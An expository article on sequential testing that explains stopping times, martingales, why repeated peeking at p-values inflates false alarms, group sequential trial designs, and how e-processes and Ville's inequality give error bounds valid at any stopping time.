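# Sequential testing and guarantees that hold at every stopping time

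## Stopping times and what a learner knows at each step

Sequential testing is the part of statistics that deals with data arriving one observation at a time, with no sample size fixed in advance. After each observation, the person or program collecting the data (the "learner") looks at everything so far and decides whether to continue. Stopping early saves time and money when the data already look clear. But textbook error calculations assume a sample size chosen in advance, which a learner that reacts to the data doesn't have.

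The running example is a learner who watches repeated flips of a coin, each landing heads (H) or tails (T). After any flip, the learner may stop and declare the coin biased or keep watching, possibly forever.

The claim under test is the null hypothesis, here that the coin is fair and that no flip influences another. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines a null hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, and the learner wants to know whether the data can show that the true distribution lies outside that set. For the fair coin, the set contains one distribution, which gives every sequence of n flips probability 1/2ⁿ. The null hypothesis that heads has probability at most 1/2 contains a range of distributions, one for each probability from 0 to 1/2. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it contains one distribution and composite if it contains more than one.

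A false alarm, also called a type I error or false positive, happens when the learner declares the coin biased although the null hypothesis is true. The level α is the largest probability of a false alarm that the test allows, and if the null hypothesis is composite, this limit must hold under every distribution in it. Suppose α is 5 percent and the learner has decided on exactly five flips. If it declares a bias when all five are heads, the probability of a false alarm is 1/32, about 3.1 percent, which is below α. If it declares a bias when all five match, heads or tails, the probability is 2/32, or 6.25 percent, which is above α. A learner that cares about bias in both directions therefore needs six matching flips out of six (2/64, again about 3.1 percent). A learner that doesn't declare a bias cannot raise a false alarm because, as Hemerik points out, failing to reject the null hypothesis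 is not a claim of any kind. For the same reason, it has not certified the coin as fair.

These figures assume that the learner commits to looking at exactly six flips. A learner that keeps flipping until it sees six matching flips in a row will eventually see them even if the coin is fair, so its false alarm probability is 1. To specify what a learner may do instead, we need to define precisely what it knows at each step.

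### The record of the flips

Lorig (2026) builds that account from this same experiment in *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes*. Ω is the set of all infinite sequences of heads and tails, and an event is a set of such sequences, such as "the first flip is heads". After each flip, the learner can settle an event if the learner can say for certain whether the actual sequence belongs to the event.

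Before the first flip, the learner can settle only two events, Ω and the empty set, because the actual sequence is certainly in the first and certainly not in the second. These two events make up F_0. After one flip, the learner can also settle "the first flip is heads" and "the first flip is tails", so F_1 has four events. After two flips there are four possible beginnings (HH, HT, TH, TT), and the learner can settle any event made by combining them, such as "the two flips match", which is HH or TT. F_2 therefore has 2^4 = 16 events, and F_3 has 2^8 = 256. Nobody has to list them, because F_t is shorthand for all the events that the first t flips decide.

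The growing sequence F_0, F_1, F_2, ... is called a filtration. Each F_t contains the one before it, so the learner forgets nothing. Each F_t is also a σ-algebra, which means that if the learner can tell whether an event happened, it can also tell whether the event failed to happen, and if it can tell whether each event in a list happened, it can also tell whether at least one of them did.

Whoever sets up the problem chooses what goes into the record. Someone who hears only the total number of heads after two flips cannot tell HT from TH, and so knows whether an event happened for only 8 of the 16 events that the full record settles. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, usually let the record hold exactly the data so far, but they sometimes discard information to make it coarser or add outside randomness to make it richer.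 Every definition below is relative to a particular record.

A quantity is adapted if its value at step t is known once step t has been observed. The number of heads so far is adapted, since after HTH it is 2 whatever comes next. So is the proportion of heads so far. The number of heads in the first ten flips is not adapted, because at step 3 seven of those flips are still to come. Technical papers call the value at step t "F_t-measurable", which *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) explains as known when the information in F_t comes out.

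A quantity is predictable if its value for step t is fixed before the outcome of step t is seen, so that F_{t−1} already determines it. Bets are the natural example, since a casino takes no stakes after the ball has landed. *Implications of contrarian and one-sided strategies for the fair-coin game* sets out the betting as a protocol. Count heads as x = +1 and tails as x = −1, and start with a capital K_0 = 1. In round n the gambler first names a stake M_n (a negative stake is a bet on tails), then the coin lands, and then the capital changes to

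K_n = K_{n−1} + M_n x_n.

The stake is predictable. The capital is adapted, but it depends on the flip, so it is not predictable unless the stake is zero.

Suppose the gambler stakes half her capital on heads if the last flip was heads, and otherwise stakes nothing. The flips come up H, H, T. She stakes nothing on the first flip, since there was no earlier one, and still has 1. She stakes 0.5 on the second and wins, which gives her 1.5. She stakes 0.75 on the third and loses, which leaves 0.75. Her third stake depended on the first two flips, so a predictable quantity can be random. It only has to be fixed before the flip it applies to. It may even come from an elaborate estimate based on past data, as Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) note in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* for the bets in their own test.

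### Which rules for stopping are allowed

Write τ for the step at which the learner stops, with τ = ∞ if it never does. Since τ depends on the flips, it is random. It is a stopping time if, for every t,

{τ ≤ t} lies in F_t.

The event {τ ≤ t} is the set of all sequences on which the learner has stopped by step t. The condition therefore requires that the first t flips always determine whether the learner has stopped by then. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) uses {τ = t} instead, which requires that the learner can always tell whether to stop now. When time runs in whole steps, the two conditions allow the same stopping rules.

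"Stop at the third head" is a stopping time because the flips seen so far always determine whether the learner has stopped. By step t, the learner has stopped exactly when the first t flips include at least three heads. After three flips, this is true only of HHH. After four, it is true of five of the 16 possible sequences: HHHH, HHHT, HHTH, HTHH and THHH.

The rule "stop just before the first tail" is not a stopping time, although it picks out a definite step in every sequence that contains a tail (step 2 for HHT…). A learner that has seen one head should stop at step 1 if the next flip is tails and continue if it is heads, but it hasn't seen that flip yet. The event "the stop has come by step 1" consists of the sequences that begin with T or HT. Determining whether it has occurred requires the second flip, so the event belongs to F_2 and not to F_1. The rule fails even at step 0, where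 the learner would have to know whether the first flip will be tails. Stopping one step later, at the first tail itself, gives a stopping time.

Lorig draws the same contrast between the first and last times that a process hits some value. The first time heads leads tails by three is a stopping time. The last time heads and tails are level is not, because when they are level the learner cannot know whether they will be level again. *Information on trajectories* (2026) uses the broader term "random time" for any whole-number time that depends on chance, whether or not the learner can tell from the record so far that it has arrived.

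Many ordinary rules are stopping times. "Stop after ten flips" is one, so a guarantee that holds at every stopping time also covers every fixed sample size. The earlier of any two stopping times is also a stopping time, as in "Stop at the third head or the tenth flip, whichever comes first." A learner that can only make a limited number of flips can therefore add that limit to any stopping time and still have a stopping time.

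A sequential test can now be defined in one line. *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales* (2022) identifies the test with a stopping time τ, the step at which the learner rejects the null hypothesis; τ = ∞ means that it never rejects. For the coin, then, a false alarm is the event that τ is finite although the coin is fair, and a test has level α if

P(τ < ∞) ≤ α under the null hypothesis.

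This condition limits the chance that the learner ever declares the coin biased, whether at the sixth flip or the six-thousandth. It does not involve a sample size.

### Fair and unfavourable games

The tool for meeting that condition is a gambler's wealth. A process M, adapted to the record and with finite expected values, is a martingale if its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value:

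E[M_{t+1} | F_t] = M_t.

It is a supermartingale if the left side is at most equal to the right. (The "super" misleads nearly everyone at first. A supermartingale tends to fall.)

Hemerik illustrates the martingale with a gambler who wins or loses one euro in each round, with equal chances, and who currently has 40 euros. Her expected wealth after the next round is

½ × 41 + ½ × 39 = 40.

The history does not enter. She may have climbed to 40 or slid down to it, and the sum is the same. Nor does the horizon: her expected wealth ten rounds from now is also 40, because each further round leaves the expectation where it was. Now give her a coin that lands heads only four times in ten, and let her go on betting a euro on heads:

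0.4 × 41 + 0.6 × 39 = 39.8.

This is an unfavourable game, and her wealth is a supermartingale that loses 20 cents a round on average.

Varying the stakes does not help her. If heads has probability p, a stake M_n changes the capital by M_n(2p − 1) on average. With a fair coin this average is zero for every stake, whether on heads or tails, so any predictable betting scheme produces a martingale. With p below one half it is negative for every positive stake on heads. A gambler who only bets on heads therefore has a supermartingale under each distribution in the composite null hypothesis "heads has a probability of at most one half", and the theory includes supermartingales largely because of hypotheses like this. The scheme must be predictable, meaning that she chooses each stake before seeing the flip. Otherwise she could set M_n equal to x_n and collect a euro every round from a fair coin.

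Peeking at the future when deciding to stop does the same damage. Let the gambler bet one euro on heads each round, and let her leave just before the first tail. With probability 1/2 she leaves with nothing gained, with probability 1/4 she is one euro up, with probability 1/8 two euros up, and so on. The average is a profit of exactly one euro, out of a fair game, and she never loses. If she leaves at the first tail, which is a stopping time, she has to pay for that last flip too, and the average profit is zero. (The boundary is not quite as clean as this pair suggests. *Information on trajectories* also treats "pseudo-stopping times", defined by the property that every bounded martingale keeps its starting mean there, and stopping times are only the most familiar of them.)

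Lorig stresses that whether a process is a martingale depends on both the probabilities and the record. With a coin that lands heads six times in ten, the gambler with 40 euros expects to have 0.6 × 41 + 0.4 × 39 = 40.2 after the next toss, so her wealth drifts upward. A learner can therefore treat a large profit at fair odds as a sign that the odds were wrong. To show the role of the record, Hemerik considers the extreme case where it contains the whole future from the start. The only martingales are then constants, because every future value is already known.

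### What a guarantee has to survive

Fairness in each round is not enough to protect the learner from false alarms. In Hemerik's game the gambler may run up unlimited debt. If she starts with 100 euros and leaves when she has 200, she is using a legitimate stopping time and will reach it with probability 1, although the expected wait is infinite. A learner that took such a profit as proof of bias would eventually call every fair coin biased. It needs a measure of evidence that bounds the probability of a false alarm however it chooses when to stop, even if it made no plan in advance, which is what Ramdas and colleagues ask for. Forbidding debt provides most of this guarantee, through Ville's inequality. The remaining tasks are to find bets whose winnings grow quickly when the coin is biased, to work out how much precision is lost by allowing any stopping time, and to say which information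 a learner may use when it can also decline to answer.

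## Why a bound for a fixed sample size fails when the data decide when to stop

A learner that stops as soon as the data look convincing is using a legitimate stopping time, but it lacks an error bound that covers such a rule. Robbins (1952) remarked in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* that statistical theory had until recently dealt only with samples whose size the experimenter fixed in advance. He attributed this to people consulting the statistician only after the experiment was over, if at all, and to the mathematical difficulty of working with a number of observations that is not fixed.

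### Every sample size, and the one chosen after looking

Textbook tests usually report a p-value. After n flips, p_n is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed, and a 5 percent test declares a bias when p_n is at most 0.05. The guarantee behind this is a fixed-time bound:

for every n ≥ 1, P(p_n ≤ α) ≤ α.

Ramdas (2025), in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, sets it beside the statement that a learner who watches the data would need:

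for every stopping time τ, P(p_τ ≤ α) ≤ α.

The second doesn't follow from the first. The learner may, after all, stop at the first n for which p_n ≤ α, and then the second statement becomes

P(p_n ≤ α for some n ≥ 1) ≤ α.

A fixed-time bound applies when the sample size n is chosen before seeing the data. For each n, the sequences that cause a false alarm have a total probability of at most 5 percent, but these sequences differ from one n to another. A learner who is free to stop at any time can raise a false alarm on any sequence that is unlucky for at least one n, so the probability of a false alarm at some n can exceed 5 percent. Ramdas notes that for ordinary p-values this probability usually equals 1.

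A learner that looks after every flip can exceed a 5 percent error probability within ten flips, even if it applies the correct 5 percent test for that number of flips each time. As before, the earliest possible alarm comes after six matching flips, with probability 2/64 (3.1 percent). After seven or eight flips, the test raises an alarm only if all the flips match, and the learner would already have stopped in that case. After nine flips, an 8–1 split is enough. Of the 512 sequences of nine flips, 20 are at least that lopsided (3.9 percent). Eight of these begin with six matching flips, so the learner has already stopped on them. The other 12 add 2.3 percentage points. The tenth flip adds nothing. Each of the ten tests has an error probability below 4 percent, but a learner that uses them all has an error probability of 28/512, or 5.5 percent.

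Confidence intervals fail in the same way. Ramdas considers an experimenter who stops when the lower end of a 95 percent interval for an effect first rises above zero. If the true effect is zero, the interval at that moment always excludes it, although the interval at any sample size fixed in advance excludes it at most 5 percent of the time.

### How the errors add up

With more data it is easier to work with the z-statistic Z_n, which here is the number of heads minus the number of tails, divided by √n. For a fair coin, Z_n has mean 0 and variance 1, and for large n its distribution is close to normal, so it lies beyond ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time. After 100 flips, Z_n is beyond ±1.96 if the split is 60–40 or more uneven.

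In 1969, Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the false-alarm rates for a learner who checks after every observation and stops at the first crossing. Ludbrook (2003) reprints some of these rates in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. Lecture notes by Zhang give the rates for normally distributed data at two, five and 1,000 looks.

| Looks at a nominal 5 percent | False alarms, normal data | False alarms, coin flips |
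|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | – |
| 2 | 8.3% | – |
| 5 | 14.2% | – |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | – |

The coin's rates are lower because the number of heads must be a whole number, so the test at a given n often has an error well below 5 percent. The entry for ten looks is the 28/512 counted above.

The second look adds 3.3 points to the error rate rather than 5 because half of its data were already in the first look. The z-statistics after m and after n observations have correlation √(m/n), a formula that DeMets and Lan (1994) use for clinical trials in *Interim Analysis*. The correlation is 0.995 between looks after 100 and 101 flips, so the later look adds very little chance of error, but it is only 0.1 between looks after 100 and 10,000 flips. New chances of error come from multiplying the sample size, which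 is why the error rate in the table rises by about 18 points between 10 looks and 100 and by about 16 more between 100 and 1,000.

The same correlation shows why the probability of a false alarm approaches 1 as testing continues. Suppose the data are normal and the statistic is still inside ±1.96 after n observations. After 100n observations it equals 0.1 times its old value plus 0.995 times an independent standard normal quantity. A false alarm is least likely if the old value was exactly zero. Even then, it occurs whenever the new quantity exceeds 1.97 in absolute value, which has a probability of 4.9 percent. So every hundredfold increase in the data brings at least a 4.9 percent chance of a false alarm, whatever came before. The probability of getting through k such increases without one is at most 0.951^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

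### The law of the iterated logarithm

A classical theorem gives the size of these swings. Write D_n for heads minus tails. Its typical size is √n, but over a long run its peaks are larger, and the law of the iterated logarithm states how much larger:

with probability 1, the limit superior of D_n / √(2n log log n) is 1.

If the flipping never stops, the lead of heads over tails keeps returning close to √(2n log log n), and it exceeds that curve by any fixed percentage only finitely often. The same is true of the lead of tails over heads. (The natural logarithm is taken twice, hence "iterated".) Dividing the lead by √n gives the z-statistic, whose peaks therefore follow √(2 log log n). This curve grows very slowly but without limit. It is 1.97 at a thousand flips, 2.29 at a million and 3.30 at 10^100.

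The double logarithm comes from the number of nearly independent looks at the data. A new look is nearly independent of the previous one only if the sample size has multiplied in between, so n flips contain a number of such looks roughly proportional to log n. The largest of m independent standard normal values is about √(2 log m), and replacing m with log n gives the curve's √(2 log log n).

A stricter threshold therefore delays the failure but does not prevent it. At a single planned look, the z-statistic has less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 5. If sampling never stops, it will still cross 5 with probability 1, although the curve √(2 log log n) reaches 5 only when n has more than 116,000 digits. A boundary that holds at every sample size must rise as n grows. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) concludes that no constant requirement for significance can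 work in experiments with no limit on their running time, although a requirement can come arbitrarily close to constant.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) simulated this coin, with its sides scored +1 and −1, in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. They plotted several kinds of 95 percent interval for its mean along one run of 100,000 draws, then used 10,000 replications to estimate the chance that an interval has missed the true mean, zero, at least once so far. Two of the methods are fixed-time: the usual normal approximation, and an interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no approximation and is wider. The Hoeffding interval misses zero when the z-statistic passes about 2.72. At any one large n that happens less than 1 percent of the time, but because this threshold is also constant, the z-statistic eventually passes it if the run continues long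 enough. The other two are confidence sequences. Their intervals are wider still, but their cumulative chance of a miss stays within 5 percent however long the run.

In practice, the error rates in the table matter more than the limit. A false alarm that eventually occurs with probability 1 can take longer to occur than any experiment lasts, and even after 1,000 looks almost half of all learners with a true null hypothesis have raised no alarm. But after only ten looks the error rate is 19 percent, nearly four times the nominal rate.

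### Evidence that people stop this way

Statisticians have long objected to letting the data decide when to stop. Ramdas and colleagues trace the complaint to William Feller, who saw the practice in 1940 in research on extra-sensory perception, where a run of card guesses could end when the results happened to favour the psychic. In 1954 Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". A more recent case is a well-known experiment on "power posing", the idea that an assertive posture has measurable benefits. The lead author, Dana Carney, later disowned the conclusion, partly because the team had peeked at the data. They had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way because, she wrote, it "seemed like saving money".

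Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56 percent admitted that they had checked their results for significance before deciding whether to gather more data. About 16 percent admitted that they had stopped earlier than planned because they had the result they hoped for, or 23 percent in a group whose honesty earned money for charity. The psychologists were asked whether they had ever done these things, so the figures don't show what share of published findings is affected. Only 36 percent of those approached took part, and people may well under-report such practices.

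Records of actual stopping decisions are better evidence, and commercial websites keep them. In an A/B test, a company assigns visitors at random to one of two versions of a page and compares, say, how many click. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) uses daily records of 2,101 such tests, all begun in April 2014 on the platform Optimizely. Customers could watch a "chance to beat the baseline" (100 percent minus a one-sided p-value) change daily and could stop whenever they liked. To test whether this figure influenced their decisions to stop, the paper compares days on which it fell just short of a round threshold with days on which it just passed it. Whether a test stands at 89.4 or 89.6 percent is close to pure chance, but the screen showed 89 in one case and 90 in the other, so if stopping jumps at the threshold, the displayed number caused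 the jump.

They found such a jump at 90 percent, where the odds of stopping rose by a factor of five to eight, and another at 95 percent. Using a model with two types of customer, they estimated that 57 percent of those whose tests came near the 90 percent line used it to decide when to stop. They also estimated that about 73 percent of all tests compared versions with no real difference. The false discovery rate (the share of declared effects that are not real) was therefore already high, and stopping early raised it from 33 to 42 percent among the customers who did so.

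The estimate is less certain than it sounds. The researchers tried 15 widths for the zone around 90 percent. At least one of their two models detects a jump at the 10 percent significance level for nine of those widths, and at the 5 percent level for four. A later version by the same team, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), estimates that 73 percent of customers stop at the line, with the false discovery rate rising to 40 percent.

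By contrast, Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, found essentially no excess of p-values on the favourable side of the usual thresholds in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform. According to their simulations, they would have detected a modest effect. They suggest that firms learn from experience and, unlike academics, lose money on false findings. The two studies differ in method as well as platform, since the first follows the decision to stop day by day and this one examines the experiments' p-values. The habit is well documented among psychologists, but how common it is in business remains an open question.

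### Looks planned in advance

Medical researchers met this problem early, because continuing a trial after the answer is clear leaves patients on the worse treatment. The classical solution is the group sequential design, in which the trial's statisticians plan a limited number of looks at the data and divide the permitted error among them.

The crudest correction divides the 5 percent error limit equally among the looks, so each of ten looks is tested at a level of 0.5 percent. This is stricter than necessary because each look reuses data from the earlier ones. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson, a student and co-author of Armitage, with a two-page note that explained the exact correction in a way doctors could follow. Under that correction, testing each of ten looks at a level of 1.07 percent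 gives an overall error of 5 percent. McPherson added that the protocol should state the number and timing of the looks in advance.

A trial can divide the allowed error unequally among its looks at the data. DeMets and Lan compare three schemes for five evenly spaced looks, each with an overall two-sided error of about 5 percent. Each entry is the z-statistic at which the trial stops and declares an effect.

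| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

Pocock's constant limit makes it easiest to stop early. The O'Brien–Fleming limit at look k of five is 2.04 × √(5/k), which falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last. Stopping at the first look therefore requires very strong evidence, but the final limit is close to the ordinary 1.96, so the trial needs only slightly more patients than one without interim looks.

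A trial of the heart drug propranolol in 3,837 patients used O'Brien–Fleming limits for seven looks. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82, above the limit of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the monitoring board had met by the calendar, while the limits assumed equal numbers of deaths between meetings. The limits also made no provision for an extra meeting if the board had wanted one a month later.

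With the alpha spending function of Lan and DeMets (1983), planners fix how much of the 5 percent error probability a trial may have used by the time a given fraction of the planned data has come in. Suppose this amount is proportional to the fraction. A first look at 30 percent of the data may then use 1.5 percent, which means a critical value of 2.43. If the next look comes at 50 percent, it may use one more percentage point, and the statisticians calculate its critical value from the joint distribution of the two test statistics. Each critical value depends only on the current and earlier looks, so nobody has to settle the number or dates of the looks in advance.

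This meets many of the needs of a learner that checks its data repeatedly, but it still requires a planned end because it relies on the fraction of the data already seen, n/N, where N is the target sample size. A learner that may flip the coin forever has no N. A learner that reaches its N with a nearly convincing result has already used its full 5 percent error allowance, so any further look that could end in a declaration raises the error probability above 5 percent. Pocock's threshold of 2.41 keeps the error probability within 5 percent for at most five looks. If the learner keeps adding groups of data, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the test statistic will eventually cross that threshold with probability 1.

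A lesser weakness is that the calculation assumes the dates of the looks don't depend on the results. A worried board may schedule an extra look because the last one came close. DeMets and Lan report that someone who exploited this as fully as possible could double the error rate, but that the increase is small with the usual spending functions.

Ludbrook writes about laboratory research, where there is often no plan for when to stop. A researcher guesses a group size, finds the result not quite significant, adds a few animals, tests again, and continues until p reaches 0.05 or the researcher gives up. He concludes that none of the methods for clinical trials fits this practice. He is more lenient towards a researcher who narrowly misses significance, uses the data to recalculate the group size, and then tests once more at the full 5 percent, arguing that the final analysis needs no adjustment.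 That argument conflicts with the table of looks. The researcher would have accepted a significant result the first time, so the first test already carried a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and the second can only add to it.

The learner can avoid planning an end by dividing α among infinitely many looks, giving look k a level of α/(k(k+1)). These levels sum to exactly α, so the chance of a false alarm at any look is at most α, and the learner may stop whenever it likes. But the method is crude because it adds up the chances of error as if the errors never overlapped, even though looks after 1,000 and 1,001 flips share nearly all their data. If α is 5 percent and the learner looks after every flip, the thousandth look has a level of 0.000005 percent. To declare a bias at that look, the learner needs heads to lead tails by about 172, whereas a single look planned for 1,000 flips would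 need a lead of about 62.

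## How one inequality covers every stopping time

Tracking a gambler's wealth gives a less conservative bound than dividing α among infinitely many looks. If she bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds and cannot go into debt, the probability that she ever multiplies her money by 20 is at most 1/20, however long she plays. Jean Ville proved this in his 1939 thesis. The proof is short and depends on how stopping affects a fair game.

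### Leaving a fair game

A martingale has the same expected value at every fixed step. The optional stopping theorem extends this to a stopping time τ:

E[M_τ] = E[M_0],

provided that at least one of these conditions holds:

- τ never exceeds some number of steps fixed in advance;
- τ has a finite expected value, and the expected size of the next change, given the past, never exceeds some fixed amount;
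- the process stays between two fixed limits up to τ.

For a supermartingale, the same conditions give E[M_τ] ≤ E[M_0].

The proof is easy when the gambler must leave by a fixed flip N. Leaving at τ has the same effect as staying until flip N and staking nothing after τ. These stakes are predictable, because F_{t−1} determines whether τ has come by step t − 1, so she knows before flip t whether to bet on it. Her wealth is therefore still a martingale, and its expected value at flip N is the amount she started with. The argument fails for a rule such as "leave just before the first tail", because her stake would then depend on the flip she is betting on.

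The doubling strategy shows why the theorem needs a condition. The gambler bets one euro on heads, doubles her stake after every loss, and leaves at the first head. If that head comes at flip k, she has already lost 2^(k−1) − 1 euros and then wins 2^(k−1), so she always leaves one euro ahead. The head comes with probability 1, after two flips on average. But the number of flips, her stakes and her debt have no limit, so all three conditions fail.

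If she must leave after ten flips at the latest, she wins one euro with probability 1023/1024 and loses 1,023 euros with probability 1/1024, so her average profit is exactly zero. A later limit makes the loss rarer and larger, but the loss still lowers the average by almost one euro. With no limit, the loss has probability zero and no longer affects the average, so her average profit is one euro.

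A gambler who cannot borrow cannot do this. Her wealth never falls below zero, so the only thing that can drop out of her average is a rare, huge gain, and losing that can only lower it. Suppose she starts with one euro and stakes everything on heads at every flip. After n flips she has 2^n euros with probability 1/2^n and otherwise nothing, so her expected wealth is 1 for every n. If she leaves only at the first tail, she is certain to leave with nothing. For a nonnegative supermartingale, then,

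E[M_τ] ≤ E[M_0] for every stopping time τ,

with no condition on τ. To prove it, stop at the earlier of τ and N, where the bound holds, and let N grow. Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits, says that nonnegative quantities cannot gain expected value in the limit. The bound even covers rules that may never stop. As Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) note in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, a nonnegative supermartingale settles down to a limit with probability 1, and M_∞ stands for that limit.

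### Test martingales, e-values and e-processes

A test martingale is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and is a martingale under the null hypothesis. It is the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit, bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds and never borrows.

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, one example is the payout of a ticket that pays 32 if five flips all come up heads and nothing otherwise, since its expected value is 32 × 1/32 = 1. Ramdas and colleagues interpret the e-value as the result of a bet in which a bettor buys the ticket for 1, and a larger payout is stronger evidence against the odds used to price it.

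An e-process is a nonnegative process that is an e-value at every stopping time. Every test martingale is an e-process, by the result for nonnegative supermartingales, but some e-processes are not even supermartingales. Suppose that under the null hypothesis, heads has probability either 0.4 or 0.6. One gambler bets against 0.4. Heads multiplies her wealth by 5/4 and tails by 5/6, which is fair if heads has probability 0.4 because 0.4 × 5/4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1. A second gambler bets against 0.6 with the two multipliers swapped. The learner reports the smaller of the two gamblers' wealth.

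If heads has probability 0.4, the first gambler's wealth is a test martingale. The poorer gambler never has more than she does, so the reported figure has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. The same argument works for 0.6 with the second gambler, so the figure is an e-process. Yet after one head the poorer gambler has 0.83, and with the 0.4 coin the expected figure after the next flip is

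0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.90.

The figure can therefore be expected to rise even though the null hypothesis is true, which a supermartingale never allows.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove that for every e-process and each distribution in the null hypothesis, some test martingale stays at or above the e-process. The wider definition is useful because some null hypotheses are so large that no test martingale for them ever grows. One example from Ramdas and colleagues is the hypothesis that the observations are equally likely to come in any order, for which useful e-processes still exist.

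### Ville's inequality

Let W be an e-process, for instance a test martingale. Ville's inequality states that

P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α under the null hypothesis.

To prove it, let τ be the first step at which W_t is at least 1/α, with τ = ∞ if that never happens. At each step the learner can see whether W has reached 1/α, so τ is a stopping time.

Let σ be the earlier of τ and a fixed horizon N. Then σ is also a stopping time, so E[W_σ] ≤ 1. For a test martingale, this inequality requires only the optional stopping theorem for bounded stopping times.

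Next apply Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 has a probability of at most 1/c of being c or more. (If the probability were higher, those cases alone would push the mean above 1.) With c = 1/α this gives

P(W_σ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

If W has reached 1/α by step N, then σ = τ, and W_σ is at least 1/α. Therefore P(τ ≤ N) ≤ α.

This bound does not depend on N. As N grows, the event τ ≤ N expands to the event τ < ∞, so P(τ ≤ N) rises to P(τ < ∞), which is also at most α.

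Rejecting the null hypothesis when W first reaches 1/α is therefore a sequential test of level α. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

Markov's inequality gives P(W_n ≥ 20) ≤ 1/20 for any single step n fixed in advance. Ville's inequality gives the same bound on the probability that wealth ever reaches 20. A gambler can stop when her wealth reaches 20, and her expected wealth is still at most 1. The sequences on which she reaches 20 contribute at least 20 times their total probability to that expectation, so their total probability is at most 1/20. A constant threshold therefore works for wealth, but none works for the z-statistic, because fixed-time p-values have no such bound over all steps together.

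The bound can be exact. Suppose the gambler starts with one euro, stakes one euro on each flip and leaves when she has either 0 or 20. Her wealth stays between two fixed limits, so by the optional stopping theorem her expected wealth when she leaves is exactly one euro. If p is the probability that she reaches 20, then 20p = 1, and p is exactly 5 percent. A gambler who stakes everything on heads each time moves through 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. She passes 20 only by landing on 32, which has probability 1/32, or 3.1 percent. Jumping past the threshold is called overshoot, and it is the main reason the probability falls below the bound. Ramdas and colleagues describe overshoot as minor in practice.

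The inequality also applies partway through a game. If W is a nonnegative supermartingale, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α times its present value is at most α, given everything known so far. A learner whose wealth has dropped to 0.5 therefore has at most a 2.5 percent chance of later reaching 20 and raising a false alarm. At a wealth of 10, the bound is 50 percent, so the remaining risk may be large.

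### Stopping times, random times and the first failure

Ville's inequality bounds the probability that something ever goes wrong, whereas the learner wants a guarantee for the moment at which it stops. Howard and colleagues prove that the two guarantees are equivalent. Let A_t be the event that a method is in error at step t, and suppose that F_t settles whether A_t has happened. Then these three statements are equivalent:

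- the probability that A_t happens for at least one t is at most α;
- P(A_T) ≤ α for every random time T;
- P(A_τ) ≤ α for every stopping time τ.

If a time is infinite, an error "at" that time means an error at infinitely many steps.

Bounding the probability of ever being in error is equivalent to bounding the probability of error at every random time, and also to bounding it at every stopping time. An error at a random time T is an error at some step, however T was chosen, so the first bound implies the second. The second implies the third because stopping times are random times. To show that the third implies the first, let τ be the step of the first error. It is a stopping time because F_t determines whether an error has happened by step t. The method is in error at τ exactly when it is ever in error, so a bound that holds at τ also bounds the probability of ever being in error.

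The learner may be unable to follow this rule. If the error is that an interval misses the true mean, the learner would have to know the true mean to detect it. The proof still works because τ is a stopping time. The true mean is a fixed number, so the data up to step t determine whether the interval misses it. A guarantee at every stopping time therefore covers rules that only someone who knew the truth could follow.

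Because the error bound covers random times, it is useful for looking back after an experiment ends. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who stops at time τ and then asks what the estimate was at τ/2. The bound holds at τ/2, even though nobody could have known at that point that the experiment was half over. It also holds at any past step a critic picks because the estimate looks worst there.

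### Expected wealth and hindsight

An e-process has a bound on its expected value at every stopping time, and that bound does not extend to random times. Suppose a gambler stakes her only euro on one flip of a fair coin, which leaves her with 2 or 0. She can stop before the flip or after it, and her expected wealth is 1 either way. But her highest wealth is 2 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, since she had one euro before the flip. The expected maximum is

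½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5.

To collect it, she would have to stay for a winning flip and leave before a losing one.

If she keeps staking everything, her expected maximum wealth over n flips is 1 + n/2, which grows without limit, while her expected wealth is still at most 1 at every stopping time. The proof about errors does not carry over to the maximum, because when wealth reaches a new peak, the learner cannot tell whether a higher one will follow. A learner that could see errors would recognise the first one at once, and later errors would not change the fact that one had happened.

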